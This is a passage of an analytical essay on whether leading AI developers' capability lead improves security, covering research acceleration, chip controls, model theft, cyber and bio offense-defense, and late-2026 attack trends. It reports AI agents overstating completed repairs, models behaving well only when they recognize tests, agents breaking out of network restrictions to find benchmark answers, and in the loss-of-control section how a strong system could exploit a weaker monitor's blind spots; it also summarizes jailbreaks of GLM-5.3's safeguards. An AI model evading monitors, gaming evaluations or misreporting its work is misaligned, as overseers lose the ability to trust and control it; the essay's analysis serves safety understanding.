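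A twofold speedup in overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve between two and three times as fast to double the total. Ho's numbers give a similar result. For progress to rise from 0.55 units a year to 1.1 while computing power still contributes 0.25, algorithms must contribute 0.85 instead of 0.3, which is 2.8 times as much.

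Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic employees informally reported a twelvefold benefit. Cotra doubts that the company could have got the same result by hiring any number of people.

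A follower without such tools would fall far behind. After one year, it would have made one year's progress at the old pace, while the leader would have made two. But followers do get such tools a little later, by renting the leaders' public models or downloading open-weight ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research. Followers can't rent the models that the leaders keep to themselves. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic published in December, counts three such models since August. The one from November scored well above the company's best released model.

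If followers go through the same acceleration as the leaders some months later, their lag in months stays about the same while the gap in ability grows. That favors whoever is in front, whether or not they are safety-minded. Kaplan wrote in December that AI developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors with no human in charge. A company that insists on human oversight may have to wait for people to check the work, while a careless competitor at a similar level wouldn't. This is one of the more believable ways for a careless developer to overtake a careful one.

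### Is computing power still a barrier?

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave some encouragement to developers trying to catch up with the leaders. He disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best in the world at release. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that he credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms but still regarded computing power as an important foundation.

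Dozens of companies and most middle-sized governments could afford a training run of that size. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If a developer gets 40% of that and pays $2 per chip per hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million and take 30,000 chips a little over three months.

However, they couldn't use it to produce Anthropic's models, because they don't know how. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家. If that is right, the run is cheap only for a developer that has already spent billions finding out how to do it, and much of the barrier is now knowledge rather than chips. Leaks would then be more dangerous, because a follower that obtained the methods would need far fewer chips than most people had assumed.

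That possibility worries people who hope to limit dangerous AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for such plans. A reply pointed out that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the strongest ones may well have used more computation. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

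The United States has tried for years to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, but Chinese companies have avoided some of the restrictions by renting computers in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centers completely.

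That would increase its lag even if each new model were as close to the leaders on release as before. If a developer is three months behind on release day and releases a model every six months, its lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. With one release a year, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. The lag on release day would probably increase too, though other Chinese developers might fill some of the gap. The report comes from people with an interest in how Washington sees the rule, so the doubling is a rough indication at best.

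Fogelson and colleagues think chip controls can preserve a lasting gap in abilities that have no upper limit. If an ability does have a limit, they think the controls only delay the restricted country from reaching it, as long as that country's chips and algorithms keep improving at all. If they are right, chip controls are better suited to slowing a rival that wants to lead than to keeping a particular hacking skill away from it forever. The number of chips somebody has also limits how many copies of a model they can run, including stolen or downloaded ones.

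### What if rivals can steal whatever the leaders build?

No leading developer has shown that it could stop a well-funded intelligence service from stealing its model weights if the service made them a top target. To have a good chance, a company would probably need isolated computers, closely vetted staff and strict limits on who uses the model and how. These measures would be hard to maintain for a business that releases something new every few months. So when a safety-minded developer builds a more capable model, a rival may end up with it too, and the rival can remove the safeguards.

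A state might need 18 months to reach a dangerous level of AI capability by itself. If a careful foreign developer races to get there first, succeeds in six months, and has its weights copied by the state's spies two months later, the developer has led for two months. The state gets the dangerous model ten months earlier than it would have if nobody had raced ahead, so the effort has badly failed if its purpose was to protect people from that state.

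Defenders of the capability-gap argument reply that a theft can fail, and that even a successful one gives the thief one model, while the victim keeps its researchers and methods and goes on to build the next. They add that a state with few chips can't run a stolen model on the same scale as its owner. And if the state would have developed a comparable model only four months later anyway, theft gains it four months at most.

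The first three answers are good, and they explain why theft alone seldom turns a follower into a leader. The fourth has a drawback, because if a lead is so short that stealing it hardly matters, it can't have been giving much protection either. None of the four helps if the rival needs only one working copy of a model above some threshold.

The value of a lead depends on whether the leader can protect its models from theft. A developer with ordinary corporate security may have a real advantage over unsophisticated criminals and competitors that don't spy, but its advantage over a capable state is much less certain. It would be odd to justify faster training by citing the threat from that state while leaving the model weights where the state could steal them. Concern about the state also supports spending more on security first, and sometimes delaying a model until the company can protect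 it.

### Who could actually get ahead?

The table gives a rough judgment for each type of actor, assuming that the leaders keep working at about their present speed.

| Actor | Money | Chips | Talent | Likely routes | Is a lead plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminals | Thousands of dollars | A few, or rented | Varies, usually modest | Download, hosted service | No |
| Organized crime | Millions | Rented | Good at crime, little AI research | Download and further training, hosted service, perhaps theft | No, except in a narrow skill |
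| Terrorist groups | Usually small | Few | Scarce | Download, hosted service | No |
| State agencies | Very large in rich states | From few to very many | Strong in spying, mixed in AI | Theft, help from national companies, download | Level, yes; ahead, only with strong developers at home |
| A rival state's companies | Billions | Many, but restricted | Excellent | Training, distillation, download | Possible, more so if the leaders slow down |
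| Careless companies at the frontier | Billions | Very many | Excellent | Training | Yes |

A lone criminal with $10,000 has no reason to train a model. On the sixfold estimate, they could not afford today's $100 million training run for about five years, and somebody will have published a better model for free long before then. What they can do depends almost entirely on what developers release and how well developers guard their hosted services.

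Criminal organizations can do somewhat more. One with $5 million to spend could in theory repeat today's $100 million training run in about 20 months, once the cost has fallen that far, but it would have to hire researchers who can earn a great deal legally, and the resulting model would be outdated. It would make more sense to download an existing model and train it further. A gang might also buy stolen weights or bribe an employee for them. It would then match a leading developer until that developer's next model, but no gang could produce that next model itself.

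Terrorist groups have the same routes to AI as criminals, and usually fewer skilled people. They matter here because some of them would use a weapon that criminals would avoid as harmful to their profits. A small group that wants to make one pathogen wants help with a few hard steps, so it gains nothing from leading AI development. Other developers being ahead doesn't stop the group from downloading whatever is published, but the group also needs laboratories and materials that no model can supply.

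State agencies can spy for years, and some can order companies in their own country to cooperate. An agency with good spies but no strong AI industry can catch up for a while and then fall behind again. An agency with both could steal a frontier model and have skilled developers build on it. For a state that already has many chips, this is the most plausible way to turn theft into a lead. An agency could also use the strongest model without overtaking anyone if the leading developer is in its own country and works for it. If such an agency means harm, a strong position for its country's AI companies increases the danger.

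A rival state's companies are the only foreign competitors likely to get ahead through their own research. Chinese developers have excellent researchers and were only months behind in 2026, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a better algorithm can partly make up for having fewer chips. But Chinese developers have limited access to chips, and at least some may rely on distillation, which stops working as they catch up. To pass the American leaders, they would probably need either a long American slowdown or a discovery that the Americans missed. Some of these companies might be more careful than the leaders they replaced.

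A careless company that is already near the front could take the lead with its own chips and researchers, without spying or luck. When Ho and colleagues compared models in late 2025, the ten best were within about 0.2 units of one another and came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress. Companies this close can change places with a single release. If the leader is safety-minded and takes an extra five months to test its next model, a less careful competitor could overtake it.

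## Do defenders need stronger AI than attackers?

Defenders can often cope with a model no better than the attacker's, and a better model isn't enough by itself to protect them. This weakens premise 4 of the capability-gap argument, that holding the stronger model decides security outcomes. How much depends on whether the danger is hacking, a biological weapon or an AI system that has escaped human control.

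A lead in AI is necessary if defenders lose without one, and sufficient if it alone keeps them safe. Most bad actors can't overtake the leading developers, so usually the defender could use one of the best models and the attacker's model is some months older.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) calculates it by dividing the defender's spending by the least an attacker could spend and still expect a chosen degree of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If a bank spends $3 million on security and thieves must spend at least $1 million to expect to get in, the ratio is three.

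Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase can favor attackers at first and defenders later. Earlier scholars had mostly treated the balance between offense and defense as a fixed feature of an era and its weapons.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of an invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops along the border, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. According to an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Small armies can easily arrange this, and if both armies grow, the attacker at first gets more troops through. But only so many soldiers can fight usefully in one place. Once the defender has filled the whole border to that density, the attacker can't outnumber it anywhere. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line,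 fortifications that France had built along only part of its frontier. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Software works similarly. Attackers look for zero days, flaws that nobody on the defending side has found yet. If a program has N flaws, and attackers find A of them and defenders find D, both at random, the expected number of zero days is

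A × (N − D) ÷ N.

If attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly all of theirs. The overlap grows as both sides find more, and once each finds most of the flaws, defenders will have found most of the ones attackers know about.

The result holds only if a defender can eventually cover every point of attack, and sometimes that is impossible. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. About 4% of the missiles get through, which on average means 0.4 out of 10 or four out of 100, so the larger attack is worse for the ship even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Firing far more interceptors at once probably wouldn't solve this, because they would get in one another's way.

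Software has a similar problem, since programmers keep adding new flaws. Defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. But Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could well happen if everyone searches with the same few AI models. To find and fix those flaws first, a software company needs a model equal to the one its attackers are likely to use, and a head start in using it.

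*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no built-in balance between offense and defense and that strategy and politics matter more, though it makes partial exceptions for AI and especially biotechnology. This is a good reason not to call AI "offensive" or "defensive" in general, but a weaker objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe, who define the balance separately for each kind of conflict, objective and set of actors.

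### A program with ten flaws

A second number belongs in the software model, because finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix. Say a program has 10 serious flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, defenders find and fix each one with probability *d*, and a share *u* of users install the fix. The expected number of flaws that attackers can still use against an average user is

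10 × a × (1 − d × u).

These are the results when attackers and defenders are equally skilled:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Everyone installs fixes | Half of users install fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | about 5 |

If everyone installs fixes, better models on both sides hurt users at first and then help them, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. If only half of users install fixes, attackers keep gaining as models improve, until both sides find every flaw. When both sides have equal skill *s* and a share *u* of users install fixes, the number of usable flaws peaks at s = 1 ÷ (2u). If *u* is 0.5, that peak is at a skill of 1, which means finding every flaw.

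Defenders with a weaker model can protect users better than defenders with a stronger one if more users install their fixes. For example, attackers might find nine of the ten flaws in a program. If defenders find all ten but only half of users install the fixes, attackers can still use an average of 4.5 flaws against each user. If defenders find only seven but 90% of users install the fixes, the average falls to about 3.3.

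The numbers in this example are invented. Real flaws differ in how much damage they allow, and an attack may need several at once or only one. But the conclusion that installation can matter more than having the better model doesn't depend on the exact figures, because *d* and *u* enter the formula in the same way.

The formula also partly supports the capability-gap argument. Defenders don't have to be ahead of attackers, but falling far behind leaves many flaws open to attack. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders find only 20%, more than seven in ten remain usable even when everybody installs every fix.

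So far the example leaves out something that makes slow installation worse. A fix is public, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. If attackers can always do this, they learn of every flaw that defenders repair, and the number becomes

10 × [d × (1 − u) + (1 − d) × a].

With *d* at 0.9 and half of users installing fixes, attackers who find 90% of flaws themselves can use 5.4 flaws, while those who find only 20% can use 4.7. Limiting the attackers' model achieves very little here because attackers can learn about flaws from the defenders' fixes. If 95% of users install the fixes, the weaker attackers can use fewer than one flaw.

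### Organizations that install fixes late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many organizations take far less care over security than theories of offense and defense assume. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

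The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. That year, thieves also took records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company, by exploiting a software flaw. Equifax had learned of the flaw in March and repaired most of its systems within days, but it missed one old web application. The attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its updates and keep an accurate list of its computers.

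A stronger model in somebody else's data center would not have changed either outcome. Software companies already write fixes fairly quickly. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, says 97% of the flaws it reports get a fix within its deadline, normally 90 days. Installing the fix often takes longer, because customers have to test the new version, schedule an interruption and find every machine that needs it. Some also have to wait for a supplier. After the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, makers of industrial controllers and network equipment took weeks to pass on the fix, and those that had gone out of business never did.

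AI makes this delay more dangerous even if organizations install fixes as quickly as before. Suppose an organization installs fixes after 60 days and attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, so the organization is exposed for 30 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. One of the two authors reports having built working attacks on several serious flaws within hours, using only the public descriptions, the programs' edit histories and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now a very old model.

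Cheaper attacks also expose organizations that used to be unprofitable to attack. If breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $2,000 on average, the criminal can expect to lose money. If the cost falls to $100, the same firm becomes worth attacking.

Murphy and Stone argue from surveys and famous cases, so their paper can't be used to estimate how many more attacks to expect. They also acknowledge that AI gives defenders some help. A model could have found Equifax's forgotten application by studying network traffic. But every company's network is different, so someone has to adapt such a tool to each one, and the organizations that need it most are the worst at doing this.

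### Experiments with AI on both sides

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave two teams of AI agents identical computers with the same weaknesses. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own while breaking into the other's. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4 for both attack and defense. Over 23 matches, the defending agents repaired at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time.

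The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter definitions of success. They made a repair and kept the computer's services fully running in 23.9% of cases, and did so with no intrusion in 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

Even so, the attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 computers. Only seven counted as complete defenses, because on many of the others the defender had repaired nothing or had interrupted a service. There were too few matches to detect a modest advantage for either side. The result is also dated, because the model is from May 2025. But a defender who is allowed to switch things off still has a much easier job than one who has to keep a business running.

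A contest between equal models can't show whether a weaker defender can hold off a stronger attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested this more directly. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a small model that an organization can run on its own machines. Alias2-mini appears to come from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work. When it played the attacker in eight simulated networks, it captured none of the 164 hidden files that counted as targets.

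As a defender, it did as well as Opus 4.6 in two of those networks. In the smaller one, which had six computers, the attacker captured all six files when nobody defended. With either model defending, the attacker captured four files when an agent guarded only one computer and none when agents could protect all six. In a network of 30 computers, guarding one computer barely helped, while guarding all of them reduced the number of files captured from 20 to zero. The results in these tests depended on how many computers were defended, and hardly at all on which model defended them.

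But in the larger network, the defenders won by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A hospital couldn't protect its patient records this way, because its doctors need to open them.

Alias2-mini did much worse in a more realistic company network with about 20 machines. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, as many as with no defender. The small model noticed the intruder ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker gained control of 45% fewer machines. These were single runs, and the defenders had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. Still, the results suggest that a weak model can handle routine protection well but may fail when it has to decide how to respond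 to an intruder.

Repairing software is also harder than it looks. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems try to attack and, separately, repair the same 209 known flaws. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161 and repaired 175. The newer model attacked 40 more flaws but repaired only three more, so it helped attackers more, at least on this test.

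Repair scores were higher than attack scores on two of five programs with flaws that had no published solution, and lower on the other three. Heldt and colleagues warn that the two scores measure different things, so the size of the difference means little. A more worrying result is that in 92 of 524 tests made after a defending agent had blocked the original attack, another attack on the same program worked.

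They also ran a longer contest in which the attacker could read each repair before responding. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but that overstates its advantage. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to say what had happened. A software company would normally discard a repair that breaks its product and try again before release. The contest shows that one quick attempt by an AI agent is a poor defense. Agents also tended to overrate their work. In 9 of the 12 cases where they reported a complete repair of one of the unpublished flaws, the repair did not fully pass the researchers' tests.

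### Hacking

Defenders have a large advantage in hacking because they own the systems. They can read their own source code, attack their own software before releasing it, divide a network into sections so that one break-in doesn't spread, and keep backups offline. Attackers have to work from outside and may see only part of the system.

Many defenders don't use this advantage, and AI won't automatically change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools. A power company can't let an unproven agent change its control systems, while a criminal whose agent crashes something loses very little. Overall, the report says the balance isn't settled and depends partly on who gets access to models, what research gets funded and what standards people set.

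Defenders therefore don't necessarily need better AI than hackers have. An organization that repairs its systems promptly can withstand attackers with equally good models. It would need better AI if an attacker were so far ahead that it could find whole classes of flaws the defender's tools miss. At present, that attacker would more likely be a state with a secret model than a criminal with a downloaded one. Better AI is also not enough by itself, because an organization that leaves known holes open for months can fall to attackers with much worse models.

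A lead still gives defenders time. Open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in AISI's July tests, and AISI describes this gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The simulated networks in those tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so attackers may have to wait longer for models good enough to use against a well-run company. But the extra time helps only if defenders use it, and Equifax left its forgotten application unrepaired for nearly five months.

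### Biology

A company can repair its software with an update, but defending people against a biological attack requires noticing the outbreak, identifying the cause, and developing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine or drug. AI may greatly speed up the design work, but it helps less with clinical trials, manufacturing and getting treatments to people.

A hypothetical outbreak shows why the slow steps matter. It starts with 10 cases and doubles every two weeks, and a vaccine takes 4 weeks to design and 26 weeks to test, make and distribute. By the time the vaccine arrives, there are about 330,000 cases. A better model that cut the design time to almost nothing would reduce that to about 82,000, while halving the time for the other steps instead would reduce it to about 3,600. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behavior, so these figures are useful only for comparing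 the scenarios.

Most assessments conclude that biology favors the attacker. In August 2025, the research organization RAND published a study of the question by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes as finding a tilt toward offense. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, adds that four of the five asymmetries RAND identified favor malicious use. One is that a pathogen copies itself and spreads, while a vaccine has to be made and delivered. Another is that a single vial of something dangerous costs far less than protecting a population against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same RAND study, so these sources reflect one detailed analysis that several people found convincing.

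Attackers can also benefit from AI without having the best model. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. That help remains just as useful to attackers even if defenders have better models.

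An attacker with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and skilled people, and each gives defenders a chance to intervene. For more than twenty years, companies that make DNA to order have checked requests against lists of known pathogens and toxins. The Commission considers these checks increasingly inadequate. AI tools can design dangerous proteins that are on no list, and *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that current filters don't reliably catch them. The paper calls for a network of factories ready to make countermeasures, and for approval procedures that regulators have agreed on in advance.

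Many of the other defenses don't depend on advanced AI. Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of a disease whether or not anyone has identified it, and stockpiled protective equipment works on the first day of an outbreak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also wants more investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and tracing an attack to its source. Better models would help with these tasks, but only if people collect the samples and run the laboratories.

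Having stronger AI than attackers is clearly not enough to defend against biological attacks. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a well-prepared country could limit an outbreak using ordinary models. The outcome depends more on when models that can help with such attacks reach people who would misuse them, and on how much protection exists by then. A leading developer that builds such a model first gives defenders more time to prepare if it keeps the model away from attackers, but only makes the danger arrive sooner if it releases the model without adequate safeguards.

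### An AI system out of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, the attacker is the AI system itself. The most capable system is also the one whose motives are most in doubt, so even the leading developer may have no stronger system to defend against it. The developer would then have to rely on weaker systems that it has more reason to trust, for example because they are too limited to plan a deception or because people have used them safely for a long time.

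A weaker system can monitor a stronger one. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a monitor may recognize an attempt to copy a password file even if it couldn't have planned the attempt. The monitor also gets many chances. Suppose a system needs to take 20 suspicious actions to escape, and the monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each one. If those chances are independent, the system escapes unnoticed about 1% of the time.

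The monitor's chances of catching each action may well not be independent. A capable system could learn what the monitor overlooks and do only that, in which case taking 20 actions is no more likely to get it caught than taking one. False alarms are also a problem. If the strong system takes 100,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, people have to review 1,000 alerts every day, and tired reviewers start approving them without much thought.

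Testing beforehand is less reassuring than it used to be, because models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system might behave well in a test only because it has recognized it as one.

The weaker side's main advantage is again ownership. The developer controls the computers, network connections and permissions, and can shut the system down. It can also use weaker models to search for holes in these barriers before running the stronger model behind them. But the barriers can fail. Heldt and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and break into servers at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to a benchmark, not trying to seize power.

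If a system escaped and copied itself to other people's computers, its developer would lose most of these advantages. Weaker systems could still help find the copies, repair the flaws the copies were using and warn the owners of the machines. Nobody knows whether that would be enough against a much more capable system.

The capability-gap argument is strongest here if the escaped system came from a careless developer some months behind the leading developers. A safety-minded leader could then use a more capable system against it, and might need to. This would help only if the leader had good reason to trust its own system. Otherwise there would be a second system whose loyalty was in doubt, stronger than the first and with permission to act against it.

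If the dangerous system belongs to the leading developer, a lead over rivals is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, though it may give the developer time to stop and check the system. In principle, people could use weaker systems to contain it, as long as they can still control where it runs.

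## What have attackers done since advanced hacking models became downloadable?

Attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and some attackers let AI agents do much of the work. But by early December the disaster some people had warned of hadn't happened, and the published evidence didn't show that the strongest downloadable models had caused the rise.

### The warnings of April 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) later collected some of that month's predictions. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if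 the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Mowshowitz wrote that "it would be chaos" and expected attackers to get unknown flaws in nearly all software.

These warnings are hard to test because none of them specified how much damage would confirm them, or by when. "Could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. Wiblin's warning is bolder, but it describes the model falling into the wrong hands in April, before defenders had used it much. Instead, a comparable model became downloadable more than four months later.

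### The release of GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's count, the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium or high severity.

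The two weeks don't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison suits their employer. But Epoch AI's researchers later used GLM-5.3 to build real attacks on a browser and met no refusals.

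Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### "Black October"

In October, so many serious flaws became public within a few days that security workers began to call the month "Black October". In *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026), the software developer Drew Silcock listed eight cases from a single week, including Linux flaws that somebody had posted in the wrong group chat. Most of the alarm was about flaws that people had found, which are easy to confuse with flaws that attackers had used.

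The most famous case began when defensive researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many of the world's websites. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), and on October 21 several European governments took websites offline. The discovery alone had disrupted public services. On October 23, Cimpanu reported in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (2026) that attackers had started using the flaws. But Sabin reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (2026) that one security team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack programs in circulation and found that many didn't work.

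Reporters disagreed about whether a second attack succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, wrote that hackers had exploited a flaw in GitLab, a system for storing and managing code, on a server belonging to the Alpine Linux project. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) described only an attempt. Alpine rebuilt the server and discovered that upgrading GitLab hadn't fixed the flaw, which was in a separate component that Alpine hadn't updated.

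Counts of flaws are therefore a poor measure of attacks. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update, two of which attackers were already using (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). A rising count can even be good news if defenders find the flaws first and users install the fixes.

A ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that provides computer services to the shipping industry, and used that access to reach more than 40 port authorities and shipping firms. It named its victims on October 12, before the PHP flaws became public. On October 29, thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters mentioned the theft alongside breaches that people had attributed to AI, but didn't say what tools the thieves had used. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies were losing large sums to hackers long before these models existed.

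### Overworked responders

Companies that discover a break-in often hire specialists to remove the intruders and work out what they took. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, and most reported large increases in breaches. The table shows some of the figures from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

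| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times the previous October |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on the previous October |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on the previous October |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on the previous October, with severe ones level |
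| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on the previous October |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Level with the previous October |

The biggest increase is in calls for help, which rise when customers are worried as well as when attackers have broken in. The PHP news gave thousands of companies a reason to call even if they hadn't been hacked. The workload can also grow without an increase in attacks. Sophos handled about as many incidents as a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, and Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20.

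Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. Even a moderate rise in attacks would have a similar effect on a firm working near its limit. For example, a firm that can take 100 cases a month and usually gets 90 rejects none. If demand rises by 40%, it gets 126 cases and has to reject 26.

The timing doesn't point clearly to GLM-5.3 either. Rapid7 described a climb that had lasted all year, and a GuidePoint analyst told Sabin that ransomware gangs had already returned from their usual summer lull before Black October. The comparisons with the previous October account for that seasonal pattern, so the increase was probably real. But EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) rightly cautions that the reports of strain don't establish that AI caused it.

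At least one gang was short of staff as well. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that when an American company tried to pay its ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait patiently.

### Attacking users before the fix arrives

Open-source developers often publish a fix in the code before users receive the new version. During this delay, called the patch gap, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Turning a fix into an attack used to take an expert a lot of time.

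Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from public security fixes for Firefox, which has about 200 million users. They gave the model a released version of the browser and only the information that was public on the day of that release. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to identify them itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, adds that the model worked without further help after a first instruction to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached ordinary users.

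The goal was to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

That price is what an attacker pays once everything is working. Epoch's researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, an average of at least $16,000 per version. An unskilled criminal couldn't pay $1,000 and expect the same result. But a gang that planned to attack every new version could spread the starting cost over many attacks, and it wouldn't need experimental controls.

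The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome, and all of them failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. The model needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent Firefox versions. Epoch reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

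Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. In August, a model capable of such work became available for anyone to download.

Equifax was slow to install a fix, but the study shows that even users who install every update on the day it comes out are exposed, because the repair becomes public before the update ships. Only the software's developer can shorten this gap, by keeping repairs secret until they are ready to ship or by releasing updates more often. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a repair that becomes public halfway between two updates still waits three or four days, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days.

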